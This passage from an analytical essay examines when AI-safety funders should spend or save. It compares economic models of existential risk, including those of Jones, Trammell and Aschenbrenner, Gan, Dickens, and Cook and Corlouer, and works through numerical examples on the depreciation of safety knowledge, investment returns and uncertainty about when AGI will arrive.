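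Founders Pledge acted on the research in 2021 by starting a fund for patient donors. It began with $1 million, according to *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*. The fund now has $3,249,320 in a low-fee global share index, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. Trammell sits on the committee that decides when to spend the money. Until an extraordinary opportunity appears, the committee makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1 percent of the fund, to keep in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR for work on measuring AI's abilities, after grants of $2,600 in 2024 and $2,000 in 2023.

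The fund is supposed to broaden its investments when it reaches $10 million, and to become independent after ten years or when it reaches $100 million. With a 5 percent return and no new donations, it would take about twenty-three years to reach $10 million. That schedule is fine for a fund meant to last for centuries, but it would protect against AI only if AGI arrives late or donors add much more money soon.

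The strategy also depends on the committee recognising the right moment to spend. Founders Pledge described 2025 as a "quiet year" and presented this as the strategy working. The grant to METR was under 0.2 percent of the fund's present value. If the period before AGI is one of the opportunities the fund was waiting for, the committee will have to start spending much faster at some point in the next few years. It will have no clear signal that the time has come, and if it waits for certainty, there may be nothing useful left to fund.

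### Shares that rise with the danger

Some donors have a reason to wait that is specific to AI. AI that can do people's work should raise the return on the capital that runs it, so shares in AI companies and chipmakers may do best when AI advances quickly. If that is also when safety money is most needed, a donor who buys these shares could have more to give then.

High investment returns alone are a weaker reason to wait than they seem. Under Ramsey's rule with δ = 1 percent and η = 2, raising the investment return r from 5 to 15 percent increases the share a donor should spend now from 3 to 8 percent, because the donor will be so much richer later that they have less need to save. If the returns to spending are logarithmic, the share stays at 1 percent whatever r is. Higher investment returns favour saving a larger share only if the returns to spending diminish more slowly than this.

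The better argument for AI shares depends on whether they grow most when money does the most good. Suppose AGI is equally likely to come early or late, and a broad share index grows by half in either case. AI shares grow to 2.5 times their value if AGI comes early and lose half their value if it comes late, so their average growth is the same as the index's. If a dollar spent does three units of good in the early case and one in the late case, each dollar invested in AI shares produces 4 units on average, while a dollar in the index produces 3. If a dollar spent instead does one unit of good in the early case and three in the late case, AI shares produce only 2 units on average and the index still produces 3.

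It isn't obvious which of these is right. An early AGI is more dangerous and more neglected, which favours AI shares. But Forethought expects that if AGI came soon, funders would run out of skilled people to pay, so extra money might achieve little. The profits also have to come early enough for funders to turn them into research before the catastrophe. If a share price tripled in the last month before AGI, the gains would do almost nothing for a project that takes three years.

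Share prices can also collapse while a technology is still spreading. The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell by about 78 percent between March 2000 and October 2002, even as internet use grew. A donor who invested $100 million in the index at its peak would have had about $22 million left at its low, and that money would have had to grow more than fourfold to recover the loss.

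AI companies could build very capable systems and still disappoint their shareholders. A donor who invests in them and expects to need the money within three or four years may have to sell while share prices are falling.

A donor's best choice of investment also depends on what other donors hold. Much of the new money that Kaufman expects for AI safety consists of Anthropic shares, so the amount available will depend on how well AI companies do. A small donor who also buys AI shares will have the least to give when the field is short of money. An ordinary index fund may be a better choice for that donor, since it would leave more money for keeping research teams together after a crash.

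## How flow and stock assumptions change the best date to spend

Estimating how much society should spend on AI risk in total is easier than estimating when to spend it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of its gross domestic product (GDP) to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head.

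Jones's model has a single period, ten years long in the baseline, and the catastrophe can happen only at the end of it. If nobody spends anything, the risk is 1 percent. Half of that risk will remain however much people spend, and each year's worth of GDP halves what is left of the other half. If X is total spending over the period, measured in years of GDP, the risk at the end is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^X.

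The best plan is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. X is then 1.58, and the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only the lives of people alive today. Most of the inputs are guesses, so Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly drawn values. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across these runs, but it was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

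The formula contains only the total, X, so it can't tell us when to spend within the ten years. A country could spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, or nothing for five years and 31.6 percent for the next five. The risk would be 0.67 percent either way. (People would probably find the second plan more painful, but that concerns their consumption and not their safety.)

Jones's model also implicitly makes the stock assumption, since money spent in the first year counts in full against a danger that comes in the tenth. If protection lasted only for the year of spending, the first nine years of the baseline plan would achieve nothing. X would in effect be 0.158, and the risk would fall only to about 0.95 percent. The same assumption explains why the best yearly amount drops to 10.2 percent of GDP when the period is twenty years. Jones points out that more years of investment can make up for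 less investment in each, which is true only if the results accumulate.

### Safety in two growth models

Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, the draft of a paper from 2020, has both guards and walls. In this model of a whole economy, some people produce consumer goods and others produce "safety goods", such as laboratory protections that keep a dangerous virus from escaping. The hazard rate at any moment is

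δ × C^ε × H^(−β),

where C is current consumption, H is the current output of safety goods, δ is a constant, and ε and β set how strongly consumption raises the danger and safety goods lower it. Safety workers make H with the help of safety technology, B, which scientists have built up over the years. B never depreciates, but H has to be produced afresh all the time. If every safety worker went home, H would be zero and the hazard would rise without limit, no matter how good the technology was.

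B therefore lasts, but it protects people only while somebody is using it. If β is 1 and doubling B doubles what each worker produces, then doubling B lets society halve the hazard with the same number of safety workers, or keep the hazard the same with half as many. Research done early keeps its value in this model, while safety goods protect people only in the year they are made.

Aschenbrenner also lets existing safety technology affect the pace of further research, through a term B^φ in which φ can be positive or negative. If φ is positive, earlier ideas make later ones easier to find, which is an extra reason to start early. If φ is negative, later ideas are harder to find because early researchers have used up the easy ones.

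In Aschenbrenner's equations, only the technology accumulates, not safety goods such as inspections. A funder would therefore want to pay for research early and for most of the inspections when there is something dangerous to inspect. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) instead describes society in this model as accumulating the safety goods themselves, which would mean that a year of inspections protects people for ever.

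A later paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, drops the separate safety technology. Its hazard rate is

δ × A^α × x^β,

where A is the general level of technology and x is the share of its possible consumption that society actually enjoys. (A means remaining hazard everywhere else in this section.) The rest, 1 − x, is what society sacrifices for safety, for example by banning a profitable but risky process. In the paper's simulation α is 1 and β is 2. Doubling the level of technology then doubles the hazard if people go on consuming the same share. But if they keep consumption where it was and put all of the gain into safety, x halves and the hazard also halves. So technology makes safety more affordable, and that benefit lasts. The sacrifice is a pure flow, because a society that goes back to consuming everything loses the protection at once. The best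 sacrifice this year doesn't depend on how much anyone sacrificed before.

In this model, it can be best to sacrifice no consumption for safety for a long time, and then to sacrifice more and more. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they will pay more for safety. In the simulation, the present is year 75 and the hazard starts to fall around year 100. This is a poor reason for a safety funder to wait twenty-five years, because the argument from wealth doesn't apply to a foundation whose money is already reserved for safety rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also call the long wait a potentially unappealing feature of the model. It occurs because the first dollars spent on safety aren't especially effective, and a small change to the hazard function would make some early sacrifice worthwhile even while the danger is rising.

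The latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025), says technological progress can lower risk in two ways, by bringing technological solutions sooner and by making society more willing to pay for safety. Both papers are about how fast technology as a whole should advance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) points out that they treat technology as one-dimensional, while a funder of safety research is trying to change its direction.

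Gan's model is the simplest case of a lasting stock. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, that lasts without anyone working to maintain it. The hazard at every later date is e^(−S) times what it would have been without that knowledge. In the baseline, a month of safety research at its usual share of a laboratory's computing power removes about 8 percent of all later hazard. Gan fitted this figure to other people's judgments of the risk.

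### One grant and three periods

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice between flow and stock assumptions matters. Suppose the danger from AI lasts for three periods, with hazards of 1, 5 and 20 percent. A funder can make one grant, which will cut any hazard it acts on by a fifth. The table shows the total hazard the grant removes, in percentage points.

| How long the protection lasts | Spent in period 1 | Spent in period 2 | Spent in period 3 |
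|---|---|---|---|
| Only for the period of spending (flow) | 0.2 | 1 | 4 |
| Half is lost each period | 1.7 | 3 | 4 |
| For good (lasting stock) | 5.2 | 5 | 4 |

If safety work is a flow, the grant removes a fifth of the hazard only in the period when it is spent, so it does twenty times as much good in the last period as in the first. If the work adds to a lasting stock, a grant in the first period removes a fifth of all 26 points of hazard, or 5.2 points. A grant in the second period can act on only 25 points, because the first point has already passed. If half of the knowledge is lost each period, a grant made in the first period removes 0.2 points in that period, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third.

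(These are points of cumulative hazard. The probability of catastrophe falls by a little less, but the ranking stays the same.)

The stock assumption reverses the order, but spending in the first period removes only 30 percent more risk than spending in the last, because most of the danger comes at the end and either grant is in time for it. Waiting is therefore better if early work is less than 77 percent as useful as work in the last period. If early work is a tenth as useful, as Ord guesses, the early grant removes about half a point and the late one still removes 4, so waiting is much better even though no knowledge is lost.

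Interest has a similar effect. If the funder can invest the money, spending in the first period is best only if the return is below 4 percent a period. The second period is best between 4 and 25 percent, and the third is best above 25 percent. At 10 percent, the grant removes 5.2 points if spent in the first period, 5.5 in the second and 4.8 in the third. Spending in the first period beats spending in the third only if the return is below 14 percent.

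These are returns per period, so the answer depends on how long a period is. If money grows by 5 percent a year and each period lasts one year, spending in the second period does only slightly better than spending in the first. If each period lasts ten years, the money grows by 63 percent between periods, and the grant removes 5.2 points if spent in the first period, about 8.1 in the second and 10.6 in the third. So even someone certain that safety knowledge lasts for ever can have good reason to save for twenty years, if the worst of the danger is that far away.

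Depreciation of knowledge shifts the best date in almost the same way as interest. With no return on the money, the first period is best only if less than about 4 percent of the knowledge is lost each period, and the last period is best if more than 25 percent is lost. The record of alignment research from before 2020 suggests that many techniques depreciate faster than that, at least over a decade.

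The best dates to spend also depend on how the danger is spread over time. If the same 26 points fell evenly across the three periods, a lasting grant would remove 5.2 points in the first period, 3.5 in the second and 1.7 in the third. Waiting even one period would then make sense only if the return were above 50 percent a period. In the original example, waiting gives up little risk reduction because so little of the danger comes early.

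### Course setting when direct work is a flow

Even if direct work protects only while someone is funding it, some early work can have lasting effects. Suppose other funders will run a large safety programme in the last period that would remove 8 of the 20 points. If someone finds in the first period that the programme is heading in the wrong direction, and correcting it makes it a quarter more effective, it will remove 10 points instead. This course setting removes 2 more points, while the same effort put into direct work in the first period would have removed 0.2.

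This is a tenfold advantage for a researcher, who can't save this year's labour for later. It isn't decisive for a funder, who can save the money and remove 4 points by spending the grant on direct work in the last period. Course setting would match that only if it made the later programme 50% better, or if the programme were twice as large. The case for spending money early on course setting therefore depends on how much later work there will be to improve. Ord expected a great deal, and the money that Anthropic's founders have pledged is one reason to agree.

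In this example, correcting the programme in the second period would be just as good, provided it hadn't started by then. In practice, people have to be trained and organisations staffed before it starts, and a correction is less useful once they have prepared for the wrong programme.

Training works much like course setting. A guard who trained last year is still trained this year, so a flow of direct work can depend on a stock of skill that has to be built before the danger arrives. The flow assumption is therefore compatible with acting early, but it implies that most early spending should go to things that make direct work more productive when the danger is close.

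### When waiting pays

The three-period example can be turned into a general rule for a single extra dollar. Suppose a funder sets the dollar aside today and spends it on research t years from now. Three things determine how much hazard it removes:

- The investment return, r, makes the dollar grow to e^(rt).
- Research productivity grows at a rate g, so each dollar buys e^(gt) times as much useful knowledge as it does today. This includes better tools and clearer targets.
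- The knowledge can act only on the remaining hazard, A(t), which is the danger still ahead when the funder spends the money.

The good done by the dollar is proportional to the product of the three,

e^((r + g)t) × A(t).

If knowledge never depreciates, each year of waiting removes that year's hazard, λ, from the remaining hazard, A. A therefore shrinks at the rate λ/A, and the value of the dollar grows at r + g − λ/A. Gan derives the λ/A term in the laboratory model, where an extra unit of knowledge is worth exactly the hazard still ahead and so loses value at that rate.

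With depreciation at a rate d, distant hazards have to count for less in A, because less of the knowledge will survive to meet them. A hazard v years after the money is spent gets a weight of e^(−dv). Waiting a year brings every later hazard a year closer to the date of spending, which raises its weight at the rate d. The value of the dollar then grows at r + g + d − λ/A, so waiting pays as long as

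r + g + d > λ/A.

The left side adds up the gains from waiting: more money, better research and fresher knowledge. When knowledge lasts, the right side is the share of the remaining danger that falls in the next year. This share is small early on, so the stock assumption alone doesn't favour early spending. If 2 percent of the remaining danger falls in the coming year, a 5 percent return is enough to make waiting worthwhile. As the danger nears its end, the share rises towards 100 percent and waiting stops being worthwhile.

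The size of the danger cancels out of the rule. Two funders who agree about when the danger comes will choose the same date for an extra dollar, even if one thinks the total hazard is ten times as large and so wants to spend more altogether. Jones's model is for deciding how much to spend, and λ/A is for deciding when. λ already includes the chance that a catastrophe happens before the money is spent, so a funder who also puts that chance into a discount rate counts it twice.

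The table applies the rule with a return of 5 percent a year. It shows how long before the end of the danger an extra dollar does the most good, first if the hazard is constant and then if it grows by 30 percent a year until then.

| Growth of research productivity (g) | Depreciation (d) | Constant hazard | Growing hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 years | 6.5 years |
| 10% | 0% | 6.7 years | 3.7 years |
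| 10% | 20% | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 years | 1.3 years |

A funder who expects the danger to be over in two years should spend at once in the first three rows. A funder who expects it to last another twenty-five should hold on to this dollar in all of them. Between those extremes, the best date depends heavily on the assumptions about productivity and depreciation. If a project needs two years before it protects anyone, the funder has to start it two years earlier than the date in the table, which removes most of the apparent case for waiting in the bottom row.

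The flow assumption is the limiting case in which safety knowledge depreciates extremely fast. Knowledge then reduces only the hazard present when the work is done, so waiting is better as long as r + g plus the growth rate of the hazard is above zero. A funder should therefore wait while the hazard is rising, and often for some time after it peaks, because the money is still earning a return.

### If nobody knows when the danger will come

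The table assumes that the funder knows when the danger will end. Suppose instead that AGI has the same chance of arriving every year and brings all of its danger at once. The Metaculus forecast implies a rate of about 17 percent a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute's about 3 percent. If knowledge lasts, λ/A equals that rate. With a 5 percent return and no growth in research productivity, it is better to spend now under the Metaculus forecast and to wait under the Forecasting Research Institute's.

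Depreciation does not change the best date to spend in this case. After a year of waiting, AGI is on average as far away as it was before, so new knowledge would have just as long to go out of date. The risk that early work will be out of date by the time it matters is a reason to wait only if waiting brings the work closer to the danger. Waiting does this if AGI is probably twenty years away, but much less if AGI could come in any year. Depreciation still reduces the value of research compared with things that last longer, such as general skills.

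Uncertainty does not weaken the effect of growth in research productivity, g. If g is above 12 percent a year, waiting is better even under the Metaculus forecast. Ord's tenfold improvement would require g of about 8 percent a year over thirty years, or about 23 percent over ten. If AI made each dollar of safety research ten times as productive within three years, g would be about 77 percent a year during that period. That possibility is the strongest reason to save some money for later. But if the systems that speed up safety research are also the dangerous ones, λ/A could rise just as quickly, and the funder might have only a few months to use the better tools.

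### Spreading the money

A rule for when to spend one dollar tends to put the whole budget on one date. This is usually a mistake for a large funder, because returns diminish as it spends more in the same period. Suppose that spending x in a period produces x^η units of knowledge, where η is between 0 and 1. (This η is an exponent, whereas the η in Ramsey's rule measured curvature. The curvature here is 1 − η.) If η is one half, so that returns follow a square root, spending four times as much produces twice the knowledge.

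Here is the best way to divide a budget across the three periods with square-root returns and no interest.

| Assumption | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | 0.2% | 6% | 94% |
| Half is lost each period | 10% | 32% | 57% |
| Lasting stock | 40% | 37% | 24% |
| Lasting stock, but usefulness rises tenfold from period 1 to period 3 | 1% | 13% | 85% |

Each share is proportional to the square of the points that the whole budget would remove if spent in that period. With a lasting stock, dividing the money this way removes roughly 8 points, compared with 5.2 if the funder spends everything in the first period. With a flow, it removes 4.1 points instead of 4, so the funder gains almost nothing by spreading the money out.

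Spending in the bottom row is weighted almost as heavily towards the end as it is under the flow assumption. Someone who believes in a lasting stock but accepts Ord's tenth will therefore time spending on direct research in nearly the same way as someone who thinks protection lasts only as long as the funding. Arguing about whether safety knowledge accumulates may make little practical difference until people agree on how quickly research is improving.

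When a funder can spend continuously, the last dollar should do equal good at every date, after allowing for interest. If it did more good later, the funder should move some money later, and the reverse. The value of a dollar rises with waiting at r + g + d − λ/A, so yearly spending has to grow just fast enough for diminishing returns to cancel the gain. That growth rate is

(r + g + d − λ/A) / (1 − η).

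Suppose r + g + d is 15 percent and λ/A, the share of the remaining danger that falls in the next year, is 3 percent. With square-root returns (η = 0.5), spending should grow by 24 percent a year, or about elevenfold over ten years if λ/A stays constant. If returns diminish more slowly, with η at 0.8, spending should grow by 60 percent a year, and nearly all of the money is spent at the end. If they diminish faster, with η at 0.2, it should grow by 15 percent a year, and the early years get a reasonable share. Spending peaks when λ/A rises to equal r + g + d, and then falls.

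The funder should spend something from the beginning, because under x^η the first dollar in any period is extremely productive. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard function lacks this property, which is why their society can do nothing for decades. The property seems more realistic for AI safety, where a first small grant might pay for someone who would otherwise have worked on something else. But a real project may have a minimum size, below which spending achieves nothing.

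The formula has the same form as the growth rate behind Ramsey's rule, with λ/A − g − d in place of the constant discount rate. This term can easily be negative early on, because research is improving and little of the danger is about to pass, but it becomes very large near the end. A foundation that picks one discount rate and spends a fixed share of its fund each year is therefore likely to spend too much at first and too little later, unless the danger is equally likely to arrive in any year.

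For a small donor, diminishing returns depend mostly on what others spend. If the rest of the field's spending grows by 30 percent a year and returns scale with the square root of spending, an extra dollar does about 15 percent less good each year. That cancels the gain from waiting when r + g + d is 15 percent, so the small donor should spend now. If the field's spending stays flat, the donor should wait. If all other funders already followed the best schedule, an extra dollar would do equal good at every date.

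## Two spending schedules for a funder facing AGI: Dickens, and Cook and Corlouer

A funder who doesn't know when AGI will arrive needs a spending schedule that does reasonably well across many possible dates. Dickens (2021), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, worked one out with a short computer program, and Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a far more detailed program. Both models treat safety research as a stock, so work from any year still counts when AGI arrives. But Dickens's fund never spends more than 5 percent of its capital in a year, while Cook and Corlouer's spends up to 35 percent.

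### A threshold nobody knows

In Dickens's model, all the donors who support AI safety act as one. They start with a fixed sum and decide once a decade, for two centuries, how much to spend on research and how much to invest. The AGI is friendly if their research has passed some threshold by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies.

The donors know neither the threshold nor the arrival date. Both follow log-normal distributions, which allow for guesses that are wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose the threshold has a median of $10 billion of research and a 68 percent chance of lying between $1 billion and $100 billion. The donors then have a 16 percent chance of having done enough if they have spent $1 billion when AGI arrives, and a 50 percent chance if they have spent $10 billion.

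The best schedule is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely to arrive in the current decade, and to spend about 3 percent of capital a year once the median date is within a few decades. If the median passes without AGI, spending should fall, because under the log-normal distribution the expected wait grows the longer AGI fails to appear.

Those figures are for a median date around 2050. If the median is a century away, the donors should spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1 percent a year. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 or 2 percent after that.

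These rates are low largely because the donors also want money left over. After a friendly AGI arrives, they get a benefit equal to the logarithm of their remaining capital, so spending more on research makes that benefit smaller. In an earlier version of the model, where leftover money was worth nothing, the donors spent a much larger share each decade, and under some conditions spent everything they had left at or just before the decade of greatest risk.

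William Kiely, a commenter, preferred the earlier version of the model. He argued that if a friendly AGI secures humanity's whole future, a little extra capital afterwards hardly matters, so donors should maximise the chance of getting there. Dickens didn't think the new assumption was necessarily more accurate. The model was meant to test whether an earlier AGI means faster spending, and that result is more convincing if it holds even when the money has another use. It holds in both versions, so the direction of the effect is fairly robust, although the 5 percent ceiling is not.

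The logarithm also makes the exact rates hard to interpret, because extinction counts as zero and the result depends on the unit of money. Suppose donors with $100 million could spend half of it to improve a 50 percent chance of survival. With money measured in millions of dollars, the spending is worthwhile only if it raises the chance to about 59 percent, but 52 percent is enough with money measured in single dollars.

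Another commenter asked what the model implies for labour, where the choice is between doing research and recruiting more researchers. Dickens tried a case where the field has 1 percent of the labour it needs, capacity building earns 20 percent a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan was to spend all labour on capacity building until 2050, then put about 30 percent of each decade's labour into research. Capacity building looks attractive because, at 20 percent a year, the field's labour grows from 1 percent of the requirement to almost twice the requirement by 2050. But the plan gives up on the half of cases in which AGI arrives before 2050, since nobody will have done any research by then. Dickens wasn't sure that the model handled labour correctly, and the result probably isn't reason enough to stop current research.

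The answer would change if research protected people only temporarily. Dickens (2020), in *Giving now vs. later for existential risk*, found that donors should then spend some but not all of their budget in every period. That essay covers existential risk in general, which can continue for a very long time, so there is always something to guard against. The 2021 model has a single dangerous event, so temporary protection would be useless unless it was in place when the event happened.

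### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer also imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. The funder divides its spending between research and influence. Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. Influence is control over how others develop AGI, through means such as personal contacts or legislation. The funder needs both, because a safety technique does little good if no developer uses it.

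The first equation tracks the funder's money, M:

dM/dt = r(t) × M − x_R − x_I.

The fund grows at the rate of return r(t) and shrinks by what the funder spends on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I. Two more equations give the growth of the stocks of research, R, and influence, I:

dR/dt = x_R^(η_R) × R^(α_R) − d_R × R

dI/dt = x_I^(η_I) × I^(α_I) × c(t) − d_I × I.

The exponents η set how quickly returns diminish within a year. The exponents α set whether work costs less or more as the stock grows, and d are the depreciation rates. The factor c(t) falls over time as more groups compete to influence AI developers, so a dollar buys less influence each year.

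The funder's preparedness, S, combines the two stocks:

S = (γ × R^ρ + (1 − γ) × I^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here γ is the weight on research and ρ sets how well one stock can replace the other. With Cook's guesses of 0.6 and 0.3, a funder with 50 units of research and 50 of influence has a preparedness of 50. A funder with 100 units of research and no influence has a preparedness of 18.

The chance that AGI goes well if it arrives at a given moment is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

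Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀))).

The chance of success is 50 percent when preparedness reaches S₀, and l sets how steeply the chance rises there. Extra work raises the chance most around S₀, and little when preparedness is far below S₀ or success is nearly certain.

Finally, the funder chooses the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−δt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t and δ is a discount rate for other disasters that would make the work useless. In words, the model takes the chance of success at every possible arrival date, weights it by how likely that date is, and adds up the results. The equations have no simple solution, so a computer searches for the best schedule.

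(Two of these equations differ from the published ones, which contain slips. The printed formula for Q lacks an exponent of −1, which would make every probability greater than 1, and a sign error in the influence equation would make influence grow when it should decay.)

### The inputs

The table shows the main inputs, with what each one implies.

| Input | Value | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $4 billion | About 15% of the effective altruism movement's money, rounded down |
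| Return on money | 20% a year, falling to 8.5% | A rapid rise in donations that slows down |
| Research exponent | 0.3 | Doing twice the research in a year costs ten times as much |
| Influence exponent | 0.2 | Gaining twice the influence in a year costs 32 times as much |
| Research depreciation | 3% a year | Half is still useful after 23 years |
| Influence depreciation | 25% a year | Half is left after 2.8 years |
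| Discount rate | 2% a year | Success in 2100 counts for 21% as much as success in 2022 |

The research exponent is a strong reason to start early. With an exponent of 0.3, $400 million spent evenly over ten years buys five times as much research as the same sum spent in one year. Waiting therefore has to bring a very good return to make up for squeezing the spending into a short period at the end.

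The 20 percent return is much higher than shares normally earn because it includes gifts from new donors. Cook and Corlouer treat these gifts as interest on the existing fund, so in their model a funder who spends a dollar also loses the donations that dollar would have attracted. But a new billionaire's gift probably doesn't depend much on whether an older foundation has kept its savings. If the gifts would come anyway, saved money earns only the market return, and the funder should spend faster than the model implies. Cook and Corlouer tried preliminary versions in which new money arrived separately, and doubted that this change would affect their advice much.

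The 3 percent depreciation rate for research looks too low by their own reasoning. They guessed that between 1 and 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. They divided the logarithms of these figures by 38 years and printed 12 percent a year for both ends of the range, though the 30 percent figure gives about 3 percent a year. But 2050 is only 28 years after 2022, which makes the range about 4 to 16 percent a year, so the 3 percent they chose is more optimistic than either end. Their stock of research also includes skilled people, so it may last longer than work on one kind of model.

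### Results in 2022

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for three median AGI dates and three levels of difficulty. The last three columns of the table show the average share of its capital that the funder should spend each year between 2022 and 2030. The third column follows from their inputs for the S-shaped curve.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Extra preparedness needed for a 50% chance | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
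|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 5.5 units | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 10% | 22 units | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 4% | 64 units | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were spending at most 3 percent a year at the time, so even the lowest rates supported spending more. In the middle case, a $4 billion fund would have spent about $480 million in the first year, compared with $120 million at 3 percent. About half the money would have gone to research and half to influence.

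The bottom row gives ranges because the figures are inconsistent. For a hard problem, different passages give a rate of 6 or 8 percent with a 2040 median, and 5, 6.5 or 9 percent with a 2050 median. These rates are all far below the 35 percent for a 2030 median, but it is unclear whether the rate falls at all between the 2040 and 2050 medians.

The best schedules increased the discounted chance of success by 5 to 15 percent compared with spending only the returns. These gains are proportional, so if the best schedule gives a 32 percent chance of success, a 15 percent gain adds about four percentage points, which is a lot for a decision about timing.

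But spending only the returns would have been a big increase from 3 percent. With returns falling from 20 percent towards 8.5, it would have meant spending roughly 14 percent of capital a year up to 2030. The fund should therefore shrink if the median date is 2030, but keep growing in the middle case. So although Cook and Corlouer wanted faster spending, they often wanted the fund to grow as well.

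They also compared the best schedules with spending a constant 4 percent a year, half on research and half on influence. The gain was 39.3 percent for a medium problem with a 2030 median, 14.9 percent with a 2040 median and 12 percent with a 2050 median. (The 2040 figure comes from their table, but elsewhere they give about 30 percent.) For a hard problem with a 2050 median, the gain was only 1.55 percent, so a funder who held those views in 2022 had little reason to worry about the exact rate.

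### When a hard problem is a reason to save

A hard problem calls for the fastest spending if AGI is near and the slowest if it is far off, because the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as preparedness grows. In the hard case, one more unit of preparedness adds about 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success at the start, but 1.25 points, more than six times as much, once the chance has reached 50 percent. If AGI is decades away, the funder can let its money grow and spend it on reaching the steep part later. In the easy case, the funder is already close to the steep part, and a unit of preparedness adds only a third more in the middle than at the start, so the funder has much less reason to save.

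If AGI will probably arrive by 2030, a funder facing a hard problem has no time to build a larger fund. Most of its chance to help is in the next few years, so it has to spend quickly even though the returns are poor.

The size of the fund matters for the same reason. In Cook and Corlouer's tests, ten times as much money raised the chance of success from 32 to 67 percent, and a tenth as much lowered it to 9 percent. The richer fund should spend a larger share each year because it can reach the steep part soon, while the poorer one should save.

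The model only occasionally supports going further and saving for a late AGI while expecting an early one, on the grounds that an early one is hopeless. In one example where it does, the chance of success is 0.1 percent at the start, the discount rate is only 0.5 percent, and research can largely replace influence. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 can also have reason to spend fast, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence is quickly getting so expensive that the funder has to buy it early or do without.

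### Serial and parallel research

It was also better to spend more at the start when Cook and Corlouer changed α_R, the effect of past research on the price of new research, from its default of 0 to either 0.5 or −0.5. At 0.5, research gets cheaper as it accumulates, perhaps because early work divides a big question into parts that separate teams can tackle. At −0.5, it gets more expensive, perhaps because everything comes to depend on a few problems that only a few people can solve.

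The parallel case is easy to understand because early research makes all later research cheaper, and so works like an investment. Cook and Corlouer found the serial case more surprising and left it unexplained. A likely reason is that saving is worthwhile mainly because it lets the funder spend heavily later, and heavy spending achieves little if each step of research costs more than the last. The funder does better to buy the cheap early research. The funder may also shift money towards influence, which is cheapest at the start because competition raises its price every year.

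The test also changes how much research a dollar buys. With a stock of 25 units, setting α_R to 0.5 immediately makes a dollar buy five times as much, and setting it to −0.5 makes it buy a fifth as much. So part of the effect may come from research being cheap or expensive overall, rather than from its being serial. The exponent also doesn't represent serial depth very well, because a stage that needs five years would take five years however much a funder spent. A funder who believes in long stages therefore has a stronger reason to start early than the model accounts for.

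### Work that soon stops being useful

Cook and Corlouer built a second model in which direct work, such as applying safety methods to current systems, is much closer to a flow, losing half its usefulness in about seventeen months. The funder has a stock of capacity, which includes money, skills, people and trust, and can either let it grow or use it up on direct work. Capacity grows by 40 percent a year at first and eventually by 20 percent.

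With a median AGI date of 2040 or 2050, the funder should use no more than about 3 percent of its capacity a year on direct work at first, compared with 5 to 10 percent for a 2030 median. The rest goes into building capacity, which can still mean spending a lot of money. So the second model doesn't contradict the first, but it puts most of the early money into recruitment and training, much as Ord advised. Comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of whether direct work lasts, because faster growth in capacity would favour waiting even if it did.

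In this model, the heaviest direct work comes after the most likely year for AGI. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they wondered whether it refuted the model. The timing can make sense because the most likely year in a log-normal distribution can fall long before the median. In the case with a median of 2040, the most likely year is about 2027. A funder whose capacity is growing by more than 20 percent a year could sensibly wait until after 2027 for its biggest effort, since AGI would still probably be years away.

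### Spending after a warning

The main results assume that AGI arrives without warning. Cook and Corlouer also modelled a warning, which they call a fire alarm, after which the funder knows the arrival date and can spend some of its remaining money at once. The discounted chance of success rose by 36 percent if the funder could spend 10 percent of its money in the last six months, and by 56 percent if it could spend 20 percent over the last year. The prospect of a warning also made it better to spend more before the warning, perhaps because last-minute spending has the same effect as a bigger fund and makes the steep part of the curve easier to reach.

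These figures probably shouldn't guide anyone, because Trammell found a mistake in the calculation. Cook and Corlouer expected last-minute research to have very poor returns, so they lowered the research exponent from 0.3 to 0.05. This works if the model counts money in millions, since spending $400 million a year then buys 6 units of research before the warning and 1.3 after it (ignoring the effect of earlier research). But if the model counts in billions, the same spending buys 0.76 units before the warning and 0.96 after it, so research becomes more productive after the warning. Cook has acknowledged the problem and said that he hadn't recomputed the results. The schedules for 2022 to 2030 aren't affected, since they include no warning.

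Even with the right formula, the funder would need to recognise the warning. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic persuaded the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, but the same evidence is compatible with several arrival dates for AGI. A funder might spend a tenth of its money after each of three warnings, only for AGI to arrive after a fourth. The funder would also need organisations able to use last-minute money, which is a reason to fund such organisations beforehand.

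### The value of knowing the date

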